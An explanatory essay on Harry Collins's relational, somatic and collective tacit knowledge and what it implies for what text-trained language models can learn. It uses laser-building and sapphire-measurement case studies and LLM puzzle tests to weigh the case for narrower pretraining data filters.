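# Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge and what language models can learn from text

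## Tacit knowledge, text-trained models and pretraining filters

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people have not made explicit or cannot make explicit. A cyclist who can balance but cannot say how has tacit knowledge, and so does a native speaker who hears that a remark was rude but cannot state the rule it broke. Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher, coined the term in the mid-twentieth century, and it is now used in sociology, management studies and artificial intelligence research. The British sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds: relational (merely unspoken), somatic (bodily) and collective (social).

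Collins's division bears on which text AI developers should remove from training data. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mostly from written text. If some of what skilled people know is never written down, a model may be unable to learn it from text. Developers who want to keep weapons-related skills out of a model could then keep some of the writing about those skills in the training data. How far this reasoning holds depends on which kinds of tacit knowledge a skill contains and what someone wants the model to do with the skill.

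Polanyi based *The Tacit Dimension*, a short book from the 1960s, on the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, a person can recognize a familiar face among a million others but usually cannot say how. Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, notes that the slogan can be read in several ways. It could mean that nobody can say everything at one time, or that nobody could ever say it. It could also mean that each part of the knowledge can be put into words but the whole cannot, or that the parts cannot either. Stephen Henry, a physician writing in the journal of the Polanyi Society, notes that Polanyi himself rarely used the phrase "tacit knowledge" and preferred "tacit knowing", because he wanted to describe the process by which a person comes to see or understand something.

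In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of his book, Collins recalls that he had never heard of Polanyi when he wrote his first paper, on how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser. A referee told him that he was writing about tacit knowledge. Collins treats knowledge as something like a substance that people pass around. He asks how it gets from one group to another and has little interest in private insight.

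### Strings, and four ways of making knowledge explicit

Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, argues that explicit knowledge is the puzzle, although people tend to think tacit knowledge is. For nearly the whole history of the universe, things have happened without anyone telling anyone anything, so the fact that some knowledge can be told is odd and needs explaining. Tacit knowledge makes sense only in contrast to knowledge that can be told, so half the book deals with the explicit. Collins had expected to finish a first draft in about four weeks, but the book took him two years, partly because he could find almost nothing written on what explicit knowledge is.

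Collins starts with what he calls strings. A string is any physical pattern before anyone interprets it, such as ink on a page, sound waves in the air, or the marks the sea leaves on a beach. Any object is a string unless it is completely featureless or completely random. Collins wanted a word with almost no content because words like "symbol" and "icon" already carry a trace of meaning, and an explanation of how meaning gets from one person to another is circular if it assumes meaning at the start. He later thought that "thing" or the invented word "grom" might have been better than "string".

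One string can be turned into another without anybody understanding either. Someone who reads a sentence aloud turns marks into vibrations, and software can do the same. To understand the sentence, a listener also needs the language, which for Collins exists in a society. On this view, a book contains strings but no knowledge. Explicit knowledge is knowledge that strings can transfer, at least to some extent, in the right circumstances. The circumstances include who is reading, since a page of mathematics can transfer a proof to a mathematician but nothing to most other people. Some strings lend themselves to one interpretation more readily than another. Collins borrows the term "affordance" for this, but he concedes that it is a weak spot in his account and describes the term as a conceptual bandage.

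Charles Lowney, a philosopher who reviewed the book in the same Polanyi Society journal, lists the four ways in which Collins thinks people make knowledge explicit:

- Elaboration means supplying a longer string. A cook tells a friend to fry the onions until they are ready, the friend takes them off too soon, and the cook adds that they should be soft and pale gold and that this takes twenty minutes.
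- Transformation means changing a string into one that the reader can interpret. Lowney's example is a secret code turned into English. A knitter who writes out "k2, p2" as "knit two, purl two" does the same for a beginner.
- Mechanization means building a machine that does what the person does. Collins's example is a machine that scans clear print and types it out again as fast as any typist.
- Explanation means giving a scientific account of causes. Polanyi supplied one for the bicycle: a rider who tips by an angle α at speed v must steer into a curve, on the side of the tilt, whose radius r is proportional to v²/α. At double the speed, the same tilt calls for a curve of four times the radius.

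These help a learner to very different degrees. The longer recipe may be all that the friend needs. The typing machine doesn't teach anyone to type, and no human can ride a bicycle by calculating v²/α as it starts to fall. A robot with faster reactions might be able to, so Collins concluded that this part of bicycle riding is "not quite so tacit after all".

Thornton objects to that step. He argues that a typist's knowledge of the keyboard does not depend on what engineers build somewhere else, yet in Collins's scheme a new machine makes her knowledge less tacit. Thornton calls this a kind of action at a distance. He thinks Collins has stopped describing what a person knows and has begun to describe the task. In Thornton's view, the choice of strings adds to the problem, because every mechanical cause and effect transforms one string into another, and if all of that counts as explicit, it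 is hard to find anything left that is tacit.

Collins has a partial answer to the charge about strings. Replying to Lowney, who had pressed a similar point, he denied that string transformation amounts to explicit knowledge, because somebody has to be able to interpret the result. In his view, even a machine makes a process explicit only because nobody would build a machine that they could not use or interpret. Thornton seems to be right about the typist. Still, whether anything other than a practised human being can carry out a task is a real question, and Collins's scheme handles it well. It is a separate question from what a given person knows or could learn, and both arise with language models.

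### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but have not, either because they are keeping it secret or because they do not realize the other person needs to hear it. Henry gives the example of a doctor who is running late and does not notice that his patient is annoyed, which she could have told him. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in a trained body and brain, like the cyclist's balance. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, and people acquire it by living in the group. Henry's example is a flow chart for diagnosing a rash. Using the chart depends on the patient thinking the rash is worth a visit, which varies from one culture to another, and on the doctor already being able to tell a rash from a bruise or a burn.

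Collins grades the three as weak, medium and strong, according to how hard they are to make explicit. Relational knowledge is weak because people can spell it out, if only a bit at a time. Somatic knowledge is medium because it is hard for the person who has it to make explicit, but a physiologist or an engineer can in principle describe or reproduce what the body does. Collins says that nobody can make collective knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", meaning that no series of small steps leads there from what people know now. He does not rule out that some genius will one day produce a science of the social. He compares the social to gravity as Newton understood it, which nobody could see or touch but which still had consequences.

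Henry, a sympathetic reader, reports the claim more strongly, saying that collective knowledge can never become wholly explicit, even with massive supercomputers and armies of researchers. Collins's own wording is weaker. The difference matters now because Collins's claim is about what small steps from the knowledge of 2010 could reach, and later developments such as language models could make it out of date.

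Lowney also argued that if relational and somatic knowledge can in principle be made explicit, then only collective knowledge seems properly tacit, and the other two kinds are just explicit knowledge that nobody has spelled out yet. Collins sees no puzzle in this, because he counts knowledge as tacit until someone makes it explicit, and being tacit affects how people can pass it on in the meantime. Calling something tacit therefore requires saying when, and usually for whom. A workshop trick that was relational knowledge last year may be on a web page today, where a model can learn from it.

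The three kinds classify pieces of knowledge, not occupations, and Collins was taken aback when Lowney gave a master craftsman's skill as an example of the relational kind. Nearly every real activity mixes all three. A cyclist uses somatic knowledge to balance and collective knowledge of what other road users expect to get through traffic. Collins remarks that a fighter could win a bout by hitting the opponent over the head with a baseball bat, but that would not be a right move, and the group sets the standard for what counts as right.

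A study by Henry and two colleagues illustrates the mixture. They filmed doctors and patients during routine visits, then played them the recordings and asked what they had been thinking and doing. Most of the comments concerned things people had merely failed to notice, which Henry counts as relational. A few doctors said they had changed their tone of voice to suit the subject. Patients rarely mentioned this, and Henry thinks Collins might call it somatic. One patient liked her doctor because he was much kinder than the last one, a judgement that depends on knowing what passes for kindness in a doctor. Henry had nearly finished the study before he read Collins, so he sorted the comments afterwards, and another reader might classify some of them differently.

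The three kinds feel the same in use. Someone who lacks a piece of knowledge has to spend time with someone who has it, whatever the reason it hasn't been written down. Collins thinks that this likeness, together with the constant mixing of the kinds, is why nobody had separated them before. The likeness also means that someone who knows only that a skill is tacit can infer very little about whether a text, or a model trained on texts, could supply it. The unwritten part might be a few facts that a practitioner forgot to mention, which one more paragraph could supply, or it might take years of practice to acquire.

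### What a text-trained model learns from

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, developers show the network a great quantity of text and have it predict each next word from the words before it. (Strictly the units are tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation.) At every position the network assigns a probability to each item in its vocabulary. The training procedure then looks up the probability p that the network gave to the word that really came next, and adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty

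−log p(next word | preceding words),

averaged over the whole collection. If the text runs "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and the network gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5, the penalty at that point is about 0.69, using natural logarithms; at 0.9 it falls to about 0.11. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know*, explains why current models do this so much better than earlier ones. A component called attention lets the network learn which of the earlier words, near or far, bear on the word it is predicting.

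In Collins's terms, this process takes in only strings and produces only strings. Lowney quotes him as saying that a computer reads only in a metaphorical sense, because all it does is transform strings. But a collection of text contains much more than its writers set out to state. People argue in forums, apologise in letters and describe failed repairs, and any regularity in how they do so can help to predict the next word. Grammar is the clearest example, since few speakers can state the rules they follow. The publisher's summary of Collins lists the rules of language among the things that belong to society, yet Budding reports fairly robust evidence that language models learn and represent grammatical rules. Most people's inability to state something is therefore a poor reason to assume that text does not contain it.

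Good predictions can also mislead. Budding describes a vision model that labelled pictures of horses correctly. Researchers then found that it was responding to a watermark that happened to appear on every horse picture in the training set, so it could have failed on pictures without the watermark. Similarly, a model may write fluently about a craft because it has learned how practitioners talk, and its fluency alone does not show what else it has learned.

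Budding also argues that language models can have tacit knowledge, but she uses the term in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense, which differs from Collins's. Davies used it in 1990 for something between knowing a rule explicitly and merely behaving as the rule describes. An old-style expert system knows its rules explicitly because it looks them up in a database. A network that tells cats from dogs may fit the rules "pointy ears mean cat" and "slitted pupils mean cat" equally well, and its successes don't show which rule it uses, if either. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule, in Davies's sense, when nobody can simply read the rule off it but some structure inside it corresponds to the rule and produces the behaviour.

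Davies set three conditions. The first, semantic description, is that the system's inputs and outputs must stand for something, as words do. The second, causal systematicity, is that inputs that share a meaning must go through a common mechanism. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, travel to" must lead to "Paris" by the same internal route, so a network that had memorised every sentence separately would fail. The third, syntactic structure, is that those inputs must share a property that sends them down that route. Davies thought neural networks could not meet the third condition, because a network represents "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that similarity is enough. Language models place words of similar meaning near one another in a high-dimensional space, and this nearness can send inputs down the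 shared route even if they have no identical property in common.

Her main evidence comes from Kevin Meng and colleagues, who in 2022 altered the weights of the language model GPT-J so that it put the Eiffel Tower in a different city. The change carried over to paraphrases and mostly left unrelated facts alone, as one would expect if a single mechanism underlay all the sentences about the tower. Budding calls this evidence compelling but preliminary. The changes did not always spread as they should, and another team later found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, so the method may not show where a fact is stored.

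The Eiffel Tower example also shows how the two notions differ. Guidebooks to Paris print the tower's location, so for Collins this fact is about as explicit as knowledge gets. Yet if Budding is right, the same fact is tacit in Davies's sense inside GPT-J. Davies asks how a system stores a rule, while Collins asks whether people can pass knowledge on through strings. A model could meet Davies's conditions for every fact in an encyclopedia and still have nothing that Collins would call relational, somatic or collective tacit knowledge. Collins would not grant it knowledge of any kind, because he holds that machines do not share human social and intentional life.

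Almost no model in public use is trained only to predict the next word. After pretraining, developers also train models on examples of good answers, people's ratings of their replies, and tasks that a program can check, such as whether code runs. Many models also take in images or sound, and many can use tools to search the web, run calculations and, in some set-ups, control laboratory equipment. Each addition gives the model a way to get information other than through written description. A photograph can show a colour that nobody has described, ratings convey some of the raters' sense of what is rude or unhelpful, and a program that crashes gives the model an actual result rather than someone's account of one.

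A text-trained model has no body and belongs to no group, so it is a useful limiting case. Whatever a model can learn from text alone, a model that also has pictures and tools can presumably learn too. But if text alone is not enough to learn some skill, it remains open whether a model with pictures and tools could learn it.

### What a pretraining filter removes

A pretraining filter removes chosen material from the training text before the model learns from it. There is far too much text for people to read, so developers rely on automatic tests that take little compute. They may search for particular terms, or have a small model score each document for how likely it is to contain the unwanted material, and then drop every document above some threshold. Filtering differs from training a model to refuse, which may leave the information in the model's weights, where a clever prompt or further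 training can bring it out. A model that was never trained on the information has to get it from another source.

A model may piece together some of the filtered knowledge from neighbouring subjects that the filter left in. A user can also paste the missing document into the conversation, or a search tool can fetch it. Filters also make mistakes. A lower threshold removes more dangerous text but also more ordinary science, which makes the model less useful to students, doctors and researchers who use it for legitimate work. Researchers have trained models on filtered text to measure this tradeoff. It gives developers a good reason to leave in whatever text they safely can.

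Tacit knowledge seems to offer them a way of doing so. If text cannot carry a skill, then a model does not gain the skill by reading about it, and a filter that removes the text has drawbacks but no benefit. Some sociologists earlier made a similar argument that nuclear weapons could in effect be uninvented if the people with hands-on experience died without training successors. For filters, this reasoning would allow a much narrower filter than one that removes every document on a dangerous subject.

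The weak point is the word "carry", which could mean that a model performs a skill, puts some or all of it into words, or helps a person acquire it. People can often do one of these without another. Thornton cites Collins's remark that skilled typists slow down when they consciously follow the rules by which they first learned, so a person can perform very well without having the words in mind. A physicist who has never sat on a bicycle can write down v²/α. Gymnastics coaches help pupils learn vaults that the coaches can no longer attempt, or never could.

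A text-trained model cannot ride a bicycle, since it has no body to balance, but it can say a good deal about riding one. It can give Polanyi's formula, which is true but useless to a beginner. It can also suggest taking off the pedals, lowering the saddle until both feet touch the ground, and coasting down a gentle slope. This advice does not contain the skill of balancing, so the learner still has to practise, but the practice goes faster because someone who had taught many children wrote down how to arrange it. A filter that spared all writing on cycling because text cannot contain the skill of balancing would leave this advice in the training data.

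Skills that consist largely in handling words are different again. A model that drafts a tactful letter of condolence does at least part of what a tactful person does, although neither could write out the rules of tact. It is disputed whether the model has thereby acquired collective tacit knowledge or only produces text that people with such knowledge find acceptable, though the answer may make no difference to a recipient who only reads the letter.

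Each of the three requires its own evidence. To test whether a model can perform a skill, an examiner sets it the task and judges the result. To test whether it can put the skill into words, practitioners must compare its account with what they know, including what they have never published. To test whether it helps people acquire the skill, an examiner compares learners who work with the model against learners who work with books, search engines and whatever else they would ordinarily use. This comparison measures what researchers call uplift, the gain in a person's success at a task from using a model rather than other sources. A high score on a written examination is evidence about what a model can put into words, but it does not establish uplift.

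## Relational tacit knowledge, which could be written down but has not been

A text-trained model has a better chance of learning relational tacit knowledge than either of the other two kinds. Collins describes it as tacit "for no deep reason". Whether a model has learned a piece of it by a given date depends on why people kept it to themselves and whether any of them has since written it down.

### Why people leave things unsaid

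Collins drew up a list of reasons ten years before he separated the three kinds, while he was studying how physicists learn difficult measurements. Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, names five kinds of knowledge that scientists can pass on by visiting one another's laboratories:

- Concealed knowledge is whatever the expert keeps back, either to protect a trick of the trade or because a journal has no room for the details.
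- Mismatched salience arises because a new experiment has an indefinite number of variables that might matter, and the expert and the learner attend to different ones. The expert does not realise that the learner needs telling, and the learner does not know what to ask.
- Ostensive knowledge is easy to show or point at, but words, diagrams and photographs do not convey it.
- Unrecognised knowledge is a habit that affects the result although nobody has noticed that it does. A visitor can pick it up without either side realising. Collins's example is the varnish that Stradivari's apprentices learned to use.
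- Uncognizable knowledge is an ability such as forming acceptable sentences in one's native language, which people acquire by unconscious imitation.

The last of these is closer to what Collins later called collective knowledge, and he has admitted that his early writings did not distinguish the three kinds. Concealed knowledge and mismatched salience are plainly relational. Unrecognised knowledge is relational too, since people can describe the habit once somebody notices it. Ostensive knowledge is a borderline case, because the learner only has to look, but a written description may not be an adequate substitute.

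Calling secrets tacit is odd, because the people who keep them can state them. As Lynch noted in *At the margins of tacit knowledge* (2013), Collins counts them as tacit only in relation to particular circumstances and relationships.

### How laboratories learned to build the TEA laser

A TEA laser ("transversely excited atmospheric pressure") produces its beam in carbon dioxide at ordinary air pressure. In the late 1960s many laboratories were raising the pressure in gas lasers to get more power. But these lasers need an even electric discharge throughout the gas, and at more than a very low pressure the discharge tends to collapse into an arc, like a small lightning bolt. A Canadian defence laboratory solved the problem by sending the discharge across the laser instead of along it, in pulses too short for an arc to build up. It had a working device early in 1968, which stayed classified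 for two years. Most British physicists first heard of it in January 1970, from a short note in *New Scientist*.

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how the skill of building TEA lasers reached Britain. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, by asking at each who else was doing it. A questionnaire to every British physics department and searches of grant applications and citations turned up no others. He interviewed people at all seven laboratories, and later at five in North America. The laser suited his purpose because whether it worked showed clearly whether a laboratory had acquired the knowledge.

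Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several people had tried. The laser was not an especially big project. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built one of the simpler type could build another in a few days. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had a working laser. Collins did not claim that written sources could never be enough, since a laboratory might always reinvent the device.

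Some laboratories withheld knowledge deliberately. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to prove that its authors have done the thing, but never enough for a reader to repeat it. British university laboratories competed with one another. Nobody reported being refused a visit, but some hosts showed only part of the apparatus, and others answered every question truthfully but volunteered nothing. Answering only what is asked can protect a secret because visitors rarely know which questions matter (the mismatch of salience).

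Other gaps were unintentional. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A laboratory that tried to follow them could not overcome the difficulties. Meanwhile, another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes shaped roughly using templates and a file, and an American one had built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimated that not knowing this wasted perhaps six months and £2,000. The people with working lasers did not fully understand them either. One developer of a later design said that he had four theories of how it worked, and that they contradicted one another.

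Collins has since added a detail about the wiring, most fully in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026), a paper he wrote with the computer scientist Simon Thorne. A lead connected the laser's top electrode to a capacitor about the size of a car battery. A builder working from a circuit diagram would naturally stand the heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser would not work. People who had learned from a successful group mounted it upside down in a metal frame just above the electrode, because that was how the group did it. This kept the lead short, and the laser might work. A short lead has low inductance, so it does little to slow a sudden change of current. Whoever first mounted the capacitor this way probably had inductance in mind, but those who copied the arrangement did not need to think about it, and the explanation became widely known only later.

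Thornton objects in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* that it is hard to see whose knowledge this was. The copiers' leads were short because they had copied a design, and none of them seems to have been paying attention to length. He is right about the copiers, and his objection matters for anyone hoping to collect unspoken knowledge by asking for it. An interviewer who asked these people how to build the laser would have heard nothing about the lead, because they had nothing to tell. The information was in the layout of the apparatus. It was lost in the circuit diagram, which leaves out lengths, but a scale drawing would have kept it, whether or not whoever drew it knew that it mattered.

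By 1974 such drawings had begun to appear. Collins mentions an unusually detailed article in the *Review of Scientific Instruments*, with scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory decided to build a laser from it, but first telephoned the authors to ask whether the tolerances were correct. After the call, the laboratory changed the material of the electrodes.

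### Measuring the quality factor of sapphire

In his later study Collins followed a measurement that one group of physicists could make and others could not. The quality factor, or Q, of a crystal is a measure of how slowly its vibrations die away after someone sets it ringing. If the crystal vibrates f times a second and the size of the vibration falls to about 37 per cent of its starting value in a time τ, then

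Q = πfτ.

The samples in the study vibrated roughly 40,000 times a second, and at that rate a Q of 10⁸ means this takes about thirteen minutes. Physicists wanted a material with a very high Q for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. A group at Moscow State University had reported Q values of up to 4 × 10⁸ for sapphire at room temperature. For about twenty years nobody outside Moscow measured more than about 5 × 10⁷, and some Western physicists began to doubt the Russian figures.

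The experimenter hangs the crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it vibrating and watches the vibration fade. Energy can leak into the thread, its clamp or the remaining air, and every leak makes the Q look lower than it is. A low reading may therefore come from a poor crystal or poor technique.

A group from Glasgow University spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Chekhov, then worked in Glasgow for a week. They did not measure a high Q in either place. The Glasgow group spent three more weeks on a piece of sapphire Chekhov had left behind, tried twenty different suspensions and measured a Q no higher than about 2 × 10⁷. When they wrote to him, he replied that he had checked his notebooks and this piece was not as good as he had said. They still believed him, because they had watched him work. In June 1999 he came back with another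 piece, and after a week of long days they measured a Q of over 10⁸. One of the Glasgow group soon repeated the result at Stanford without any Russians present.

The Glasgow physicists learned several techniques from Chekhov. He hung the crystal on a much shorter thread and did his trial runs at a poorer vacuum, which halved the time needed to pump out the chamber. He used fine silk where Glasgow had used steel piano wire. He greased the thread with lard, or by running it along the bridge of his nose or behind his ear, and the Glasgow physicists began recording in their notebooks whose skin had supplied the grease. Above all, he kept making tiny adjustments for days before he would believe a reading, whereas they had tended to accept a value if they got it several times in one morning.

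Some of this was already in print. A 1985 book by the Moscow group mentioned that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal. It also contained a diagram with a very short thread, but a reader could easily take the diagram for a schematic sketch. The book did not convey how much these details mattered or how much care they required. Collins classes the amount of grease partly as ostensive knowledge, because there are no words for the exact quantity. One of the Glasgow physicists judged the amount by looking at the ring of grease on the crystal.

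Collins suggested that authors could easily improve their papers by reporting how many attempts a result took at first and how many it takes now, so that readers would know how long to persevere. He also recorded that an Australian group had mentioned repeating the Russian result independently, so the visits were a quicker way to learn something that people could also discover by trial and error.

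### Three routes into a model

A model could acquire such knowledge in at least three ways. Somebody may write it down later, pieces of it may be scattered across many texts, or it may follow from general science that the model has learned for other reasons. A pretraining filter can remove a later write-up fairly easily, because the document is clearly about the device. Scattered pieces are harder to catch because each may look harmless, and the filter can't remove the general science without making the model useless to scientists.

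| Why it is unspoken | Someone writes it down later | Pieces lie scattered over many texts | It follows from general science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment or lack of space | Yes, when the reason for silence lapses | Often, because hosts show different visitors different parts | Sometimes; a British and a French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians with one design |
| Mismatched salience | Yes, once learners fail and ask why, though readers may overlook a single line | Yes; learners' questions reveal what experts forget to mention | Partly; theory gives a list of things that could matter |
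| Ostensive knowledge | Only roughly | Slightly better, since many rough descriptions narrow the range | Rarely; the learner has to try |
| Unrecognised knowledge | Only after somebody notices, unless a full drawing happens to include it | Possibly, if many reports of success and failure record the feature | Yes, if the science exists and somebody thinks of applying it |

While one laboratory struggled to machine its electrodes, others had already made do with a file or a banister rail. If all of them had kept notes, a model trained on those notes could have connected the problem with the answer. The sapphire study shows a weakness of writing things down later, since a line in a book had mentioned the pork fat fourteen years before Glasgow mastered the technique. Collins has now published an account of the pork fat and the silk that emphasizes patience, which gives a model more to learn from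 than that line did.

The laser lead is a good test of how far general science can go, because the physics was old. When a capacitor of capacitance C discharges through an inductance L with little resistance, the current peaks after about (π/2)√(LC). Quadrupling the inductance therefore doubles this time, and a TEA laser depends on pulses too short for an arc to form. Engineers already worried about leads in other fast circuits. More than a year before the Canadian announcement, Morris, Tan and Earnshaw (1968) analysed how stray lead inductance affects a fast-switching component in *Inductance Effects on Capacitive Loading of a Tunnel Diode*.

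Anyone with a good physics library could have found out why the lead had to be short, but physicists went on putting capacitors on benches. Any part of the apparatus might have been at fault, so they had no reason to suspect the lead. A model might do better than a physicist working alone, because it can list many possible faults in seconds. Someone who described a laser that didn't work to a model that handles pulsed electronics well might find lead inductance among the suggestions, and could check by moving the capacitor.

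This is a guess, and it would be hard to test on a current model, which has probably been trained on later accounts of TEA lasers, perhaps including Collins's own. A right answer would then show only that somebody had written the explanation down. A fair test would need a model trained only on text from before 1970, or a device that depends on a trick nobody has published.

General science was not enough to choose between four contradictory theories of the later design. It was also misleading about the electrodes, because the equations suggested more precision than the laser needed. A model that had learned only the equations would probably have advised people to have the electrodes machined.

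### Collins and Thorne on speech and print

Collins and Thorne treat the lead as an example of how all new knowledge develops. It begins as talk within small groups of experts, and some of it later reaches print, where a consensus forms around it. Language models learn from what is printed, so they miss most of the talk. Collins and Thorne's evidence includes a case in which gravitational-wave physicists relied on largely tacit judgements to dismiss a fringe paper. They expect models to handle speech well soon, but doubt that this alone would be enough, because models are not included in the conversations that matter.

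Collins and Thorne also make the stronger claim that in many cases where a model solves a problem it failed the year before, people have since discussed the problem in writing or the developers have corrected the model by hand. People tend to conclude instead that the model has become better at reasoning. Collins and Thorne accept that better designs and training also improve models, and apply their explanation to one class of apparent improvements.

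Collins and Thorne's main example is the Monty Hall problem. A car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. The contestant picks door A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens C to reveal a goat and offers a switch to B. The contestant should switch, because A still has its original 1/3 chance of hiding the car and B now has a 2/3 chance. In 2023 Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version with glass doors. It still recommended switching, although the contestant could see the car through them. Later versions of ChatGPT got this right. Collins and Thorne presume that online discussion of Fraser's puzzle, or a correction by hand, explains the change.

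In April 2025 Collins and Thorne tried a new version of the Monty Hall problem, in which survivors of an apocalypse play for the usual car and two goats. The question is still whether the contestant should switch. After an apocalypse a goat may be worth more than a car, since it gives milk and meat and needs no petrol. A contestant who wants a goat should stay with the original choice, A, which hides one with probability 2/3. All 20 models on their panel recommended switching, and none mentioned that the contestant might prefer a goat. Collins and Thorne also put the question to people and received 14 replies. They set aside two that gave no explanation and two that disputed the standard solution. The other ten all mentioned that a goat might now be the better prize.

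The contrast is striking, but the comparison was not quite even. The people had just had the original problem and its solution explained to them, a strong hint that the next question contained a twist, while the models received only the question. One of the discarded human replies was a bare "yes", which matches the models' answer. The 20 models included several versions from the same companies, so they were not 20 independent attempts. The people were also better at noticing the goat than at the arithmetic, since two of the ten thought the remaining boxes had equal chances.

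The models probably didn't fail for lack of text, either. Many novels and survival guides discuss food and fuel after a disaster, and the models' training data very likely included some of them. Collins and Thorne themselves note that the result could be a case of what they call overshadowing, in which so much has been written about a standard problem that a model gives the standard answer and ignores a change in the wording. They take their examples from Nikhil Anand, who told GPT-4o, a model from 2024, that somebody had put a dead cat in a box with a nuclear isotope. When asked for the chance that the cat was alive a day later, it answered 50 per cent, as if this were the physicist Erwin Schrödinger's puzzle about a living cat. When Anand asked how a farmer could take one goat across a river in a boat with room for both, it proposed several unnecessary crossings. These failures to use information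 in the question are weak evidence about what text leaves out. A user who asked directly what a goat is worth after an apocalypse might well have got a sensible answer.

Collins and Thorne predicted that models would handle the apocalypse version within a year or two, because their paper would add it to the written record. The prediction is reasonable, but it makes their explanation hard to test, since a model could pass either because it was trained on the paper or because it reasons better. Collins and Thorne did not search any training data for discussions of the glass doors. Collins also tried a version with ordinary doors in which the goats defecated on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT handled it perfectly. They call this success a puzzle, and their account does not easily explain it.

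Problems that nobody has solved make a better test. When a model proves a theorem that no mathematician had proved, and a proof-checking program accepts the proof, the answer cannot have come from growth in the written record, though the methods may have. Such a result counts against their claim that models fail as soon as they meet questions nobody has written about. However, they make an exception for what they call hypernormal science, where researchers agree so completely on procedure that progress consists of solving many set puzzles. They see no reason why machines should not contribute there, and parts of mathematics might qualify.

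The reply would save the claim by limiting it to fields where people still disagree about how to proceed. That would exclude molecular biology, which is Collins and Thorne's own example of a hypernormal science. Also, unlike a laser, a proof is entirely on the page. Success with open problems is therefore good evidence that a model can go beyond published answers, but little evidence about whether it would bring up the laser's lead.

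### Getting unspoken knowledge out of experts and organisations

A model need not wait for people to write things down. It can also look for patterns in what experts do, or question them.

Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tried the first approach with mathematics tutoring. They had records of online conversations in which a young pupil makes a mistake, each with one reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and turned their explanations into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to extract the experts' way of thinking from 320 of the conversations. They then gave people with no experience of tutoring mathematics different guides or none, and had them reply to pupils who had made new mistakes.

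GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 10. Without a guide, the novices' answers scored 0.84 points below the experts'. The gap was 0.43 with the guide from the interviews, and it disappeared (–0.09) with the guide GPT-4o drew from the conversations. A guide that GPT-4o wrote without seeing the conversations did no better than the one from the interviews, so the extra improvement came from the examples of experts at work.

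The gain was mostly in how caring the answers were. The guide from the conversations did not reliably produce more useful answers than the one from the interviews. GPT-4o's guide told tutors to acknowledge the pupil's effort and to end with encouragement, whereas the interview guide offered encouragement as one option among ten. This looks like mismatched salience, in that the experts were kind to pupils but did not think to list kindness as a step. However, a language model did the scoring, and in a related experiment it rated its own answers above those of the experts, so it may favour a warm tone more than a good teacher would. Cho and colleagues asked experienced tutors to rate a sample of the answers as a check on the scores. Tutoring by text message also suits the method unusually well, because the expert's whole performance is in writing, whereas a record of what Chekhov typed would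 have contained very little of what he did.

In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025) tested whether a program could collect undocumented knowledge by questioning employees. The program tries to document a table of company data whose columns nobody has described. It questions an employee, updates its description, scores the description for gaps, and then either asks again or moves on to a colleague the employee has mentioned. In 864 simulated companies, it recovered the complete description 94.9 per cent of the time, and it could do so without reaching the one specialist who had known everything at the start.

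The employees were language models too, with no rivals and no secrets to protect, and every fact they held was already written as a sentence about a column. The simulation therefore tests the collection of scattered pieces of knowledge. It leaves out knowledge that people conceal and knowledge that nobody has recognised. In 1974 Collins criticised sociologists for treating knowledge as a set of separate packages like these.

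In Collins's study of laser building, every laboratory that passed the skill on had a working laser of its own. Two people told him of failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one. A model trained on text is in much the same position as such an intermediary, although it may have collected particulars from far more sources. One more sentence would have been enough if the learners lacked only the length of an electrical lead, but more particulars might not have helped if they lacked a manual skill that the builders had learned.

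## Somatic tacit knowledge, which is held in the body

A laser builder's steady hands depend on somatic tacit knowledge, and a fuller write-up would not have supplied them. Collins thinks this kind of knowledge is hard to put into words mainly because of how human bodies work. If he is right, that difficulty is weak evidence about whether a machine could do the task, which is a separate question from whether a text could help a person learn it.

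### Polanyi's formula and cycling on the Moon

Polanyi's formula for riding a bicycle describes a balance between two effects. Gravity pulls a tilted bicycle further over. If the bicycle steers into a curve on the side of the tilt, its wheels move back under the rider, which tends to bring it upright. The two effects cancel when

r = v² / (g tan α),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For small tilts, tan α is almost the same as α in radians, which gives Polanyi's rule that r is proportional to v²/α. For example, a cyclist who is riding at 5 metres per second (18 km/h) and tips by two degrees needs a curve with a radius of about 73 metres. A tighter curve will bring her upright, and on a wider one she will go on falling.

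She has no time to work this out. If we treat the rider and bicycle as a weight on top of a metre-long pole, an uncorrected tilt doubles about every 0.2 seconds. She also can't read her tilt in degrees or aim for a radius of 73 metres. A machine with a tilt sensor and a motor on the handlebars could measure, calculate and steer many times a second.

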